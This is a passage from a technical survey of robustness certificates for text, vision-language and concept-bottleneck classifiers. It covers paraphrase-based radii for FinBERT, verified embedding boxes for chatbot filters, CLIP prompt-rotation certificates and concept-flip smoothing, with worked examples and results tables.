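| (0.6, 0.8) | 3.69 | 0.054 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.2 |

These radii are exact only while both models respond linearly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the error from assuming linearity grows with the square of the budget. A strict certificate would need a proven limit on this error for both models, but they do not compute one for a real classifier.

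### Directions the reference misses

The semantic radius shrinks as the reference becomes less sensitive to a direction that the target uses. If the reference's response in the first direction falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the worst ratio rises from 6 to 60 and the radius falls to 0.0033. If the response falls to zero, an attacker can move the target's features in that direction without using any of the budget. The ratio is then infinite and the radius is zero.

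A direction of this kind is what Wang and colleagues call an unnecessary feature, except that the reference replaces their oracle. We can also use the condition for a flip to see when the feature is harmless. For example, the head with weights (0, 1) ignores the first direction, so its radius stays at 0.2 even if the reference misses that direction completely.

The formulas require B to be invertible, which it is not when the reference misses a direction. In their experiments, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add a small constant to the diagonal of B, equal to 0.001 times its average diagonal entry. If the reference misses the first direction in the example, this constant is 0.0005. The ratio becomes √(9/0.0005), or about 134, and the radius becomes 0.0015, although the true radius is zero. A constant ten times as large would give a radius of 0.0047. When the reference misses a direction completely,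 the adjustment can therefore produce a small positive radius whose size depends on an arbitrary choice. They found that their own results were stable when they varied the constant over a hundredfold range, which suggests that missed directions did not dominate their tests.

Missed directions are hard to rule out entirely. In the experiments, the reference has 384 features and the target has 768. To a first approximation, if the target responds to more than 384 independent directions, at least one direction must move the target without moving the reference. The experiments used between 32 and 128 random directions per sentence, or one direction for each of at most 40 generated paraphrases. Including more directions can only increase the worst ratio.

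### A test on financial news

The target in these experiments was FinBERT, a language model that labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. The reference was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence encoder. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari used 190 sentences that FinBERT classified correctly and that all human annotators had labeled the same way.

The researchers made small changes to each sentence in two ways. One method replaces each word with a blend of all the words in the vocabulary, whose weights can change gradually. The other generates real paraphrases, typically 35 per sentence, and treats combinations of them as directions.

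The predicted radius γ/√Σ_w was good at identifying vulnerable sentences. If we pick one sentence for which some paraphrase within the median budget changed the answer and one for which none did, the first has the smaller predicted radius about 91% of the time. The predicted radius had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the smallest reference distance at which a paraphrase changed the answer.

The prediction was much less accurate about amounts. At the largest budgets, the linear theory implied that about 97% of sentences could be flipped, but the generated paraphrases flipped only about 39%. This is partly because FinBERT's features move less than the linear theory predicts when the change is large. In the test with blended words, the prediction was accurate only up to a budget of about 0.03, but every generated paraphrase needed a budget of more than about 0.25. This difference in size is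 probably the most serious obstacle to using the theory for text, since a sentence can't change by less than one word or character.

The rest of the gap may come from the search, because 35 paraphrases can easily miss the most damaging one. For every sentence, the closest paraphrase that changed the answer lay beyond the predicted radius. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the radius is safe, because covering a 32-dimensional neighbourhood to within a tenth of its radius would take at least 10³² points.

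Using λ* instead of Σ_w avoids analysing each head separately, but gives much smaller radii. λ* was typically about 112 times as large as Σ_w with blended words and 30 times as large with paraphrases. Taking square roots, this makes the radius about 11 times smaller with blended words and 5 times smaller with paraphrases. Most of the movement an attacker could cause was in directions that barely affect FinBERT's answer.

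### Boxes around embedded sentences

A verifier can prove that the answer stays the same throughout a region of embeddings, without relying on a linear approximation. But most points in the region correspond to no sentence, and some of the sentences inside it may mean something different from the original sentence. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem the "embedding gap".

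Casadio and colleagues studied two filters for chatbots. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. In each filter, an existing encoder embeds the sentence and a small classifier with 30 inputs makes the decision. The proofs cover only this classifier head.

The simplest region is a cube centred on a sentence's embedding. To build a better-shaped region, the researchers embedded the sentence and edited versions of it, rotated the axes to follow the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and drew the smallest box that contained all the points. The edits to the robot questions included deleting, repeating or reordering words, while a language model called Polyjuice wrote new versions of the medical questions.

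In the table, "verified" is the share of regions where the classifier provably gives the right class everywhere, and "captured" is the share of newly edited sentences that fall inside at least one region.

| Region | Robot questions: verified | Robot questions: captured | Medical questions: verified | Medical questions: captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, 0.005 each way | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
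| Cube, 0.05 each way | 1.8% | 38.5% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around edits | 11.7% | 47.7% | 61.6% | 28.7% |
| Same box, after training | 45.1% | 47.7% | 82.2% | 28.7% |

The first row's verified shares come from a less precise verifier than the others. The row still shows that a high verified share can be misleading, because nearly all the small medical cubes passed but they contained only 10 of 11,209 new sentences. Making a 30-dimensional cube ten times as wide multiplies its volume by 10³⁰, and most of the proofs then fail. For the robot questions, the boxes have about the same volume as the larger cubes, so their higher scores come from their shape.

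An even tighter region is not necessarily better. The smallest convex region around seven embedded sentences spans at most six dimensions, so a new sentence embedded in a 30-dimensional space would almost never fall inside it.

The last row shows the effect of adversarial training, in which the researchers repeatedly searched each box for the point with the highest loss and trained the classifier on that point. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences fell by about one percentage point. Training on the larger cubes instead raised the verified share of the same boxes to 41.9% for the robot questions and 66.2% for the medical ones, so training on the boxes added 3 points for the robot questions and 16 for the medical ones. For medical boxes built from spelling changes, it added only 2 to 4 points. Simply adding the edited sentences to the training data didn't help, and it reduced the verified share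 of the medical boxes from 61.6% to 38.2%.

The 47.7% is the share of new sentences inside all boxes, including those that failed verification, although Casadio and colleagues describe it as the share inside verified boxes. If the verified boxes are typical, they contain between a fifth and a quarter of the new sentences in both datasets. Many of the same kinds of automatic edits produced both the new sentences and the boxes, so the share could be lower for questions that real users write.

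We also can't tell from a proof about a box which sentences are in it, because nobody can reliably turn an arbitrary embedding back into a sentence. To check whether a new question is covered, we have to embed it, and running the small classifier on that embedding then classifies the question without the proof. The proof is useful mainly before deployment, as evidence about whole families of rewordings.

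### Verified regions with the wrong sentences in them

A verified box can also contain a sentence from another class. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, a chatbot, to rephrase a message in which a user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the system is human. In one of Vicuna's versions, the user asks only whether the reader enjoys conversation. If a box includes this version, the proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly treat it as a question about being a robot. They propose reporting an "embedding error", the share of regions that contain at least one sentence of the wrong class.

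Their human evaluation suggests that such errors are common when a language model writes the paraphrases. Two annotators checked 50 of Vicuna's versions of sentences from the robot dataset. One judged that 20% no longer had the right label, and the other 24%. For simple edits to letters and words, the figures were 1% and 5%. The annotators often disagreed about which sentences had changed class, so these rates are rough. If each version has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a box built from five unchecked versions has a 67% chance of including at least one wrong sentence.

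Filtering by embedding similarity helps only partly. Casadio and colleagues kept paraphrases whose cosine similarity to the original was above 0.6. For the same set of robot questions reworded by Vicuna, 67% passed with the smallest encoder (all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the reference in the FinBERT tests), 79% with a larger one and 82% with the largest. Which sentences count as paraphrases can therefore depend considerably on the reference.

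Even if the reference distance measured similarity perfectly, it couldn't replace the assumption of label constancy, because small changes in meaning can cross a class boundary. In one pair, the original is a question about whether having emotions would make "you" a computer or a human, and the paraphrase is the same question about "it". Both annotators rated the meanings as very similar but agreed that the label had changed, because the second question is no longer about the chatbot.

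Training on boxes can also make a classifier give the protected answer too often. With the smallest encoder, training on boxes that included Vicuna's versions raised the share of robot questions recognised from 91.3% to 98.6%, but it also raised the share of flagged sentences that were not robot questions from 4% to 15%. With the largest encoder, that share rose from 3% to 40%. Casadio and colleagues consider false alarms acceptable in a safety filter. But a classifier that flagged every sentence would pass verification on every box, so the verified share means little without the error rate on unrelated sentences.

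### Linguistic rules instead of distances

In *The King Is Naked* (2022), Emanuele La Malfa and Marta Kwiatkowska argue that language researchers should not have adopted the definition of robustness used for images. In text, it usually means robustness to swapping individual words, which covers only a narrow range of what language can do. A sentiment classifier might give the same output after every synonym swap and still misclassify a sentence that contains negation or sarcasm. They propose testing whether a model handles whole linguistic phenomena correctly, using sentences generated from templates. In their experiments, models that were robust in the usual sense failed on complex phenomena, and training for this broader kind of robustness could improve performance on them.

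A linguistic rule can specify both a change to a sentence and how that change affects the correct answer. This is useful for negation, which reverses some answers and leaves others the same. A user who asks a chatbot whether it is "not a chatbot" is still asking about its identity, so the filter's answer should stay the same. But changing "the film was good" to "the film was not good" should reverse a sentiment classifier's answer. A certified radius can't express the requirement that an answer change. Knowledge continuity, the measure by Sun and colleagues, allows for such a change, but only on average.

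The right effect of an edit also depends on the task. Casadio and colleagues negated the robot questions but not the medical ones, because changing "pain when straightening knee" to "no pain when straightening knee" made the correct label ambiguous. An embedding distance doesn't take the task into account, so it can't reflect this difference.

For a finite template, a computer can check a rule by running the model on every sentence. Four slots with 20 options each give 160,000 sentences, few enough for a small classifier to process. This gives an exact guarantee for those sentences, and it doesn't require a reference embedding or involve points between sentences. The guarantee doesn't extend to wording outside the template, and someone has to check that the rule gives the right label for every combination of words.

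## Image properties named in words: certificates in vision-language models

A vision-language model embeds images and texts in the same space, so a user can describe a change such as "more triangular" in words and look for it in the space where the model makes its decision. Yang and colleagues use this to certify a classifier against changes described by two short texts. Their method needs no image generator and no training data for each new change, and it calculates exactly where the classifier's answer switches. The weak point is the link between the certified embeddings and real photographs.

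### Classifying images with sentences

CLIP, the model in their experiments, has one encoder for images and one for texts, and both output unit vectors. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) describes how such models learn. In each training step, the model computes the cosine similarity between every image and every caption in a batch. It divides the similarities by a small number called the temperature, then applies a softmax to turn them into probabilities. Training raises the probability of the right caption for each image and of the right image for each caption.

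To classify an image, CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the embedding of one prompt per label, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of a samosa". Every embedding has length 1, so the cosine similarity is an inner product, and the classifier is a linear head whose weights are the prompt embeddings.

### A plane defined by two prompts

Yang and colleagues describe a change with a source prompt and a target prompt. Call their embeddings u and u′. Together they span a plane through the origin. Its first axis, e₁, is u itself, and its second, e₂, is perpendicular to u and lies on the same side as u′. An image embedding z then splits into a part inside the plane, of length r, and a part perpendicular to it, z⊥. To represent the change, they rotate the first part and leave the second alone:

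z(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥.

The rotation starts at the angle of the image's component in the plane. It ends at the angle of u′ or, in a second version, at the angle of a reference photograph that shows the target property. The method needs one of these endpoints because nothing else determines what degree of the property a word like "triangular" stands for. Yang and colleagues then rescale the angle to a "semantic extent" that runs from 0 to 1.

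Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to "a photo of a gyoza" and 0.28 to "a photo of a triangular gyoza", and the two prompts have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. The rotation runs from 0.08 to 0.45 radians, and r is about 0.30. By the end of the rotation, the image's similarity to the triangular prompt rises to 0.30 and its similarity to the plain one falls to 0.27. The embedding moves only 0.11, because z⊥ accounts for 91% of its squared length and stays fixed.

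### Finding every switch exactly

One label's lead over another is the inner product of z(φ) with d, the difference between their prompt embeddings. Multiplying out the formula for z(φ) gives

lead = A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

with A = r⟨e₁, d⟩, B = r⟨e₂, d⟩ and C = ⟨z⊥, d⟩. None of the three depends on φ. The two labels tie where the lead is zero.

A cosine and a sine of the same angle add up to a single shifted cosine, so the equation becomes R cos(φ − ψ) = −C, where R = √(A² + B²) and ψ is the direction of the point (A, B). With A = 0.2, B = −0.3 and C = 0.05, R is about 0.361 and ψ about −0.983. The angle whose cosine is −0.05/0.361 is about 1.710, so the labels tie at −0.983 + 1.710, or about 0.73 radians. If the rotation runs from 0 to 1 radian, the other solution, −2.69, is out of range. The first label leads by 0.25 at φ = 0, so it stays ahead up to 0.73 and falls behind after that.

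Each pair of labels normally ties at most twice per full turn. With 100 labels, the 4,950 pairs give at most 9,900 angles to compute and sort. The answer cannot change between neighbouring angles, so checking it once in each interval completes the certificate. The calculation starts from the image encoder's output, so it avoids the loose bounds of most generator-based certificates.

In the paper's main example, CLIP recognises a photograph of gyoza. As the embedding rotates towards "triangular", the answer stays "gyoza" up to an extent of 0.77, then becomes "samosa". Rotating towards "soft" changes the answer to "dumplings" at 0.63, and rotating towards "on a plate" doesn't change it at all. In another example, making a samosa rounder changes the answer from "samosa" to "gyoza".

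These switches are plausible, but a triangular gyoza is still a gyoza. If the embedding at 0.8 represents a triangular gyoza, the certificate has located an error by CLIP, but if it represents a samosa, CLIP's new prediction is correct. The equation doesn't determine which of the two the embedding represents.

### Comparison with image sequences

To test the rotation, Yang and colleagues collected image sequences in which a property gradually increases. They fitted an arc through the embeddings of each sequence, measured the share of the arc on which CLIP keeps its first answer, and compared it with the corresponding share for the rotation. If the answer stays the same for 70% of the arc and 77% of the rotation, the discrepancy is 7 percentage points.

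The table gives average discrepancies for some of the changes. The baseline, ExactLine, blends the first image pixel by pixel into the last image. The last column shows results for the version that takes its end point from a reference photograph.

| Images | Change | Pixel blend | Target from text | Target from photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, generated | Texture | 18.1% | 7.4% | 6.7% |
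| Flowers, generated | Shape | 19.3% | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| Food, generated | Colour | 9.3% | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Cars, real | Colour | 32.8% | 11.3% | 6.2% |
| Cars, real | Viewpoint | 31.7% | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| Textures, real | Colour | 29.9% | 21.3% | 19.3% |
| Aircraft, real | Viewpoint | 31.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% |
| Aircraft, real | Background | 13.0% | 14.9% | 11.0% |

The rotation usually follows the image sequences better than a pixel blend does, but the text version did slightly worse than the blend on at least three changes. The text version's error on aircraft viewpoints is large enough to make an interval there almost useless. The photograph version has an advantage in this test because its reference is the last image of the sequence used to judge it.

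Several features of the test make the scores look better than they are. At least 8 of the 24 scores of the text version on real images are exactly zero. Yang and colleagues concede that a zero can arise when the answer never changes along the reference arc, so it provides little evidence about where switches occur. The measure also ignores which label comes next, so a rotation that switches to "samosa" and an arc that switches to "dumplings" at the same extent have no discrepancy. For the real sequences, the researchers used CLIP's similarities to rank groups of images and then picked representative ones by hand, so CLIP's representation of the property influenced the evidence used to check it.

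### How well a prompt measures a property

*On the rankability of visual embeddings* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested an assumption close to the method's, which is that similarity to a prompt measures the strength of a property. The researchers looked for directions in embedding space that sort images by a known quantity, such as a person's age or the number of people in a crowd. The table gives the rank correlation between the true order and the order along the direction, averaged over CLIP encoders, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation. The researchers searched 500 single prompts and 100 pairs of opposite prompts.

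| Property | One prompt | Two opposite prompts | Direction learned from labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (Adience) | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Crowd size (UCF-QNRF) | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Decade of the photograph | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Head tilted up or down | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Head turned left or right | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The angle in the plane depends on the ratio of the image's similarities to two prompts, so the middle column is probably the closest comparison. It suggests that words work fairly well for age and poorly for when a photograph was taken. For a head turned sideways, even a direction learned from labelled images does badly. This may partly explain the large error on aircraft viewpoints, although the rotation did much better on cars.

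In a test by Yang and colleagues, a single direction sorted images from two classes into roughly the right order. But they computed that direction from average image embeddings, so the result doesn't show that a text would have given the same direction. Telling two classes apart is also easier than measuring degrees of one property.

They also found that synonymous prompts have very similar embeddings and concluded that wording matters little, but it may matter a lot for the plane. Suppose the source prompt has a similarity of 0.9 to each of two synonymous target prompts, which have a similarity of 0.95 to each other. The second axes of the two planes then have a similarity of only (0.95 − 0.81)/0.19, or about 0.74, an angle of 42 degrees. The axis depends on the small difference between source and target, and a synonym can change much of that difference.

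### Properties that leak across the plane

The part outside the plane is supposed to hold everything about the image except the property under test, but perpendicularity to two prompts doesn't guarantee this. Research on removing social bias from embeddings has found the same problem. *BendVLM* (2024) makes a query's embedding perpendicular to directions for an attribute such as gender, but warns that the result may not be equally similar to images of men and of women. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) treats an attribute as spread over several directions, so removing a limited number may leave some trace of it, and removing more can damage other meanings.

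If shape behaves like this, z⊥ still contains traces of the gyoza's original rounded shape while the part in the plane changes to represent a triangular one. Perhaps no photograph produces this combination.

Leaks also occur in the other direction. In the example above, the similarity to "a photo of a gyoza" fell by 0.03 while the similarity to the triangular prompt rose by 0.02. The rotation can therefore bring "samosa" closer to being predicted just by lowering the similarity to "gyoza". Yang and colleagues try to limit this by using pairs of prompts that differ only in the word for the property. That would isolate the property if an embedding were a sum of separate contributions from its words. According to *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023), such a sum only approximates an embedding, and embeddings in general can't be split up this way.

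Directions learned from images also mix in other properties. Sonthalia and colleagues learned an age direction from each of two face datasets, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.36. One of them had a similarity of 0.22 to a direction for photograph quality, which is unrelated to age. So there may be no single "age direction" to find with a prompt.

A text direction can nevertheless have the intended effect. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compared emotion directions derived from texts with those derived from photographs of faces, inside models that generate text. In one model their cosine similarity was only about 0.24, but adding the text direction to the model's internal values for an image raised the probability of the matching emotion almost as much as adding the image direction did. This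 result supports using text directions to steer a model, but a certificate needs more, because at a similarity of 0.24 about 94% of the squared length of the text direction is perpendicular to the image direction.

### The gap between images and texts

Image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, which has been called the modality gap since *Mind the Gap* (2022). Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs and found a distance of 0.88 between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. A linear classifier separated the two types of embedding with 99.98% accuracy. They attribute the gap to the training method. At low temperatures, the model can reduce the loss from its mistakes by making all the similarities more alike, which packs the texts into a tight cluster away from the images. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis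 in CLIP* (2026) reports that the gap persists in SigLIP 2, a newer model that also compares images with one another during training.

Yang and colleagues allow for the gap by assuming that an image and a text with the same meaning are never more than an error budget δ apart. As with any linear head, the answer holds within δ of the rotated embedding if the winning label's lead over each rival exceeds δ‖d‖, where ‖d‖ is the length of d. In the earlier example, if ‖d‖ is 0.6 and δ is 0.05, the lead must exceed 0.03, so the guarantee extends to 0.64 radians instead of 0.73. Between 0.64 and 0.81 radians, the answer is uncertain.

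The real δ is much larger. The average distance between images and their captions can't be smaller than the distance between the average image and the average caption, so δ must be at least 0.88 for the model that Mager and colleagues fine-tuned. The lead would then have to exceed 0.53. In the example it is at most 0.41, so the certificate wouldn't cover any angle.

Yang and colleagues try a range of values for δ rather than estimating it, and sample embeddings within δ of the path. Wherever the certificate holds, the answer almost always stays the same. The theorem already guarantees this, so the experiment checks the calculation but does not show how large the gap is.

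Retraining can reduce the gap, but it does not easily reduce δ. Mager and colleagues changed the training loss so that the model also compares some images with images and some texts with texts. The mildest version of this change reduced the distance between the averages from 0.88 to 0.12 and raised ImageNet accuracy from 51.9% to 54.0%. But the typical separation between an image and its own caption fell only from 1.38 to 0.83 on their alignment score, where 0 means the two coincide. A much higher temperature reduced this separation to 0.16, but ImageNet accuracy fell to 15.5%.

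The gap also affects where the labels switch. Sharma and Saxena (2026) found in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* that a single direction accounts for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the averages. Subtracting the images' average offset along this direction changed 27% of the answers of CLIP and SigLIP classifiers. The offset gives each label a fixed bonus or penalty that depends on its prompt and not on the image. If such a bonus supplied 0.04 of the C = 0.05 in the example, removing it would move the switch from 0.73 to 0.62 radians. The certificate is still correct for CLIP, which has this bias, but a long interval may be partly due to the bonus a label gets from its prompt.

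### From a path of embeddings to photographs

A δ of 0.88 is probably too pessimistic for this purpose, because most of the offset between images and texts is common to all images, and the rotation preserves much of it in z⊥. The relevant distance is between the rotated embedding and the embedding of a photograph that shows the change.

The certificate allows very little distance of this kind. If the winning label leads by 0.05 and the two label prompts have a similarity of 0.8, the answer is safe within a distance of 0.05/0.63, or about 0.08. The photograph's embedding would therefore need a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 to the rotated embedding. For the gyoza, Yang and colleagues found that the photographs most similar to the end of the rotation had similarities of 0.91 to 0.92, or distances of about 0.4. These results don't show whether a closer photograph exists outside their dataset.

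There is direct evidence that text-based edits can move an image embedding outside the region of real images. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, added the embedding of a text such as "is not red but blue" to the embedding of a photograph. They used distances to nearby images to score how far the results lay outside the distribution of real images, with higher scores meaning further outside. The scores were 0.97 for CLIP and 0.99 for SigLIP 2. Adding a whole text embedding is a far larger step than the rotation takes, so the rotation probably strays less. But it could still stray, even though it keeps the embedding's length at 1. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that image and text embeddings lie on two separate ellipsoid shells, neither centred at the origin, which is the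 point the rotation turns around.

Dhimoïla and colleagues also offer a possible fix. They trained a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and found that some directions are active only for texts. Dropping these from the edit lowered the scores to 0.77 for CLIP and 0.61 for SigLIP 2. Yang and colleagues could likewise remove text-only directions from their prompts before defining the plane, although the rewriting is inexact and would add its own error.

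The other missing piece is a measurement of how far photographs lie from the path. Yang and colleagues compared their rotations with the arcs fitted to image sequences and found a higher average cosine similarity than for pixel blends. However, a high average does not rule out a photograph that lies too far from the path at some extent of the property. Measuring the largest distance in each of many new sequences would give a δ with a known error rate, for photographs like those in the sequences. With a tolerance of around 0.08, many of the present intervals might no longer be certified. Smoothing the image encoder would not supply this δ, because it limits how far the features move under small pixel changes, and folding a gyoza into a triangle changes far more pixels than that.

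## Concept bottlenecks: certifying against changed concepts

A prompt only suggests a direction for a property such as "triangular". A concept bottleneck model gives each named property, or concept, its own coordinate, which it learns from images that people have labelled for that property. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a design in which an encoder predicts the concepts, such as a bird's wing colour or bone spurs in a knee, and a head predicts the class from those concepts alone. If a doctor sees that the model has missed a bone spur, she can correct that concept and the head recalculates the diagnosis.

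With such a list of concepts, one can try to certify that the model's answer stays the same when any two of them change. Zhang and colleagues computed such certificates in September 2026, partly to settle a disagreement about whether concept bottlenecks make a model more robust.

### Two findings that seemed to conflict

*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that change a model's concepts while keeping its predicted class the same. On a knee X-ray, for example, such an attack can make the model report a severe bone spur without changing the overall grade. On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, the attacks could erase 66% of the targeted concepts when the encoder and head had been trained jointly, and 56% when the encoder had been trained first. Training on attacked images reduced the success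 rate to 23%.

*Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* (Rasheed, Abdelhamid et al., 2024) measured the accuracy of the class prediction instead. When pixels could change by up to 0.005, a bottleneck whose encoder was trained first was 10.7 percentage points more accurate on CUB than an ordinary network. But the ordinary network was more accurate when pixels could change by 0.001 or less, and it was about 9 points more accurate after both had been trained on attacked images.

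These results are compatible, because an attack designed to preserve the class gives no information about how stable the class is. Both studies also found that training the encoder first usually gave more robustness than joint training. Rasheed and colleagues' theoretical explanation for the advantage is weaker. They write the slope of the output as the slope of the head times the slope of the encoder, and argue that a concept encoder makes this product smaller by filtering out irrelevant variation. But their ordinary network has the same two parts, so the formula applies to both networks and doesn't show which has the smaller product.

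Neither study changed what the image shows. A pixel attack leaves the bird the same, so its concepts and class should also stay the same. Editing the model's predicted concepts is not enough to study a real change of concept either, because a predicted concept may not track the property it is named after. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined which parts of an image influence each predicted concept and found that they did not correspond to the concept's meaning.

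### One generator for both classifiers

Zhang and colleagues therefore change the concepts in the image itself. They add a concept layer inside an image generator that represents each concept as a pair of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". Swapping the two numbers flips the concept, and the rest of the generator turns the result into a new image. An ordinary ResNet-50 and a concept bottleneck built on the same pretrained network then classify the new image. Because the flip happens in the generator, the test also works for a classifier that has no concepts.

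For CUB, the researchers used 15 of the 112 annotated concepts, chosen by how often they occur. Their other dataset, RIVAL-10, has 18 concepts and about 26,000 images in ten categories that are easy to tell apart. They also shifted the generator's latent input slightly, which changes the image without targeting any concept. The table gives the share of images whose predicted class changed.

| Change | CUB, ordinary | CUB, bottleneck | RIVAL-10, ordinary | RIVAL-10, bottleneck |
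|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent change of 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Latent change of 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 concept flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 concepts flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.72% | 0.73% |
| 10 concepts flipped | 90.0% | 90.4% | 6.22% | 6.13% |

The bottleneck was less stable in all nine comparisons on CUB. Each difference was statistically significant on its own, but running nine tests makes a false positive more likely. After a standard correction for this, only the difference at five flips remained significant (p = 0.032). Even that is weak evidence, because the five 200-image samples behind each test could share images. The choice of dataset affected stability far more than the bottleneck did.

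The number of flipped concepts was also an incomplete measure of change. On CUB, a latent change of 0.5 flipped only about three concepts but changed the ordinary classifier's answer for 86.3% of images. Deliberately flipping five concepts changed the answer for fewer images. The distance that the bottleneck's own concept values moved better predicted whether the answer would change.

### A certificate that counts flips

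For latent changes, Zhang and colleagues use the Gaussian certificate of Cohen and colleagues. For concept flips, they use a method from *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019). In this case, the noise flips each concept independently with probability ρ, and the classifier labels the image generated from each noisy list of concepts.

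Suppose ρ is 0.1 and an attacker flips one concept, "striped wing". Before the attack, 90% of the noisy lists have the original value for this concept and 10% have the opposite one. After the attack the shares swap, while the noise on the other concepts is unchanged. Any noisy list with the original value therefore becomes 0.9/0.1 = 9 times less likely, and any list with the opposite value 9 times more likely.

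Let p be the probability of the winning class before the attack. In the worst case, its votes are concentrated where the attack removes the most. All the lists with the original value then vote for it, and their share falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The rest of its votes, p − 0.9, come from lists with the opposite value and grow ninefold. After the attack, the class has a probability of

0.1 + 9(p − 0.9).

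With two classes, the answer stays the same if this probability is above one half, which requires p > 0.9 + 0.4/9, or about 0.944. At p = 0.95 the probability falls to 0.55, so the answer does not change. At p = 0.94 it falls to 0.46, so p alone is not enough to certify the answer against the flip.

The same reasoning gives a threshold of about 0.994 for two flips and 0.9993 for three. More noise lowers the thresholds (at ρ = 0.2, the threshold for one flip is 0.875), but it also makes a high p harder to reach.

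Because of these thresholds, the number of samples limits the certified radius. Zhang and colleagues classified 1,000 noisy images per input. Even if all 1,000 get the same label, their lower confidence bound on p for ten classes is 0.9940, just above the exact threshold of 0.9938 for two flips at ρ = 0.1. The certified radius therefore can't exceed 1 flip at ρ = 0.05, 2 at ρ = 0.1 or 4 at ρ = 0.2, however robust the classifier is. Certifying a third flip at ρ = 0.1 would take about 8,700 samples, all with the same label.

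For a vocabulary this small, a direct check would be simpler. Only 576 lists lie within three flips of a given list of 15 concepts, and generating and classifying an image for each takes less work than drawing 1,000 samples. The result is also exact and applies to the original classifier instead of a smoothed one. Smoothing is more useful for large vocabularies, such as all 112 CUB concepts, where 234,249 lists lie within three flips.

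The theorem is also worded more broadly than its proof allows. It covers every concept vector whose yes-or-no values differ from the original in at most the certified number of places, but the proof covers only complete swaps. Changing a pair from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) flips nothing, so the distance counts as zero, although the change may well alter the image. This may matter in practice, since an attack that could move the concept values by only 0.01 reduced the smoothed ordinary classifier's accuracy from 88.5% to 80.5%.

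### Certified radii on birds and everyday objects

On CUB, the concept certificates cover almost no concept changes. The average radius was at most 0.009 flips for either classifier. A separate test with 10 concepts used the ResNet and PixPNet, which compares parts of an image with typical parts it has learned. In that test, only 1% to 1.75% of 400 images had a certificate for even one flip.

These low figures are expected. With 15 concepts and ρ = 0.1, about 79% of the noisy lists contain at least one flip. To reach 0.944, a classifier must keep its answer on about 93% of those lists, but a single flip changes the answer for more than 40% of images.

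On RIVAL-10, the averages at the three noise levels were 1.00, 1.83 and 3.00 flips for the ordinary classifier and 1.00, 1.82 and 3.08 for the bottleneck. These are close to the limits of 1, 2 and 4 set by the number of samples, so they are weak evidence of which classifier is more robust.

On CUB, the latent certificates were larger for the ordinary classifier. With noise of σ = 0.1, its average radius was 0.103, against 0.092 for the bottleneck. But the bottleneck did better against attacks through the latent space, keeping 23.5% accuracy at a limit of 0.03, while the ordinary classifier kept 8%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a real advantage of bottlenecks against geometric attacks. It could also mean that the attack follows the bottleneck's gradient less effectively, as happened when Walter and colleagues scaled up a network's weights. When the attack changed concept values by up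 to 0.01, the bottleneck did worse, with 60.5% accuracy against 72% for the ordinary classifier.

Zhang and colleagues tested how class similarity affects robustness by adding classes to RIVAL-10 that were either similar to the original ten or unlike them. With ten unlike classes and ρ = 0.1, the smoothed classifiers gave the reference label for nearly every image. With ten similar classes, the ordinary classifier did so for 89.6% of images and the bottleneck for 92.7%. They conclude that dissimilar classes generally make classifiers more robust and that a bottleneck can help when classes are similar.

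The certified radii fit this conclusion less well. At ρ = 0.2, the ordinary classifier's average radius was 1.53 flips with ten dissimilar classes and 2.60 with ten similar ones. The averages exclude images that the smoothed classifier got wrong, which favours the harder task, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The size of the vocabulary had no consistent effect. A language model proposed extra concepts for RIVAL-10, and the researchers compared lists of 18, 27 and 36. Ten flips changed 5.7%, 9.3% and 3.1% of the bottleneck's answers. The ordinary classifier, which has no concept vocabulary, had almost the same figures (5.8%, 9.4% and 2.7%). The variation must therefore come largely from how the generator draws the flips rather than from the bottleneck. Ten flips are also a smaller intervention in a longer list, changing 56% of 18 concepts but only 28% of 36.

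### Concepts with unequal influence

A radius counted in flips gives every concept the same weight. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites a case in which halving a model's error took 12 corrections when the concepts were well chosen and 43 when they were chosen at random. If one of 15 concepts alone decides the answer, the true radius is zero, even though the other 14 could all change together without any effect.

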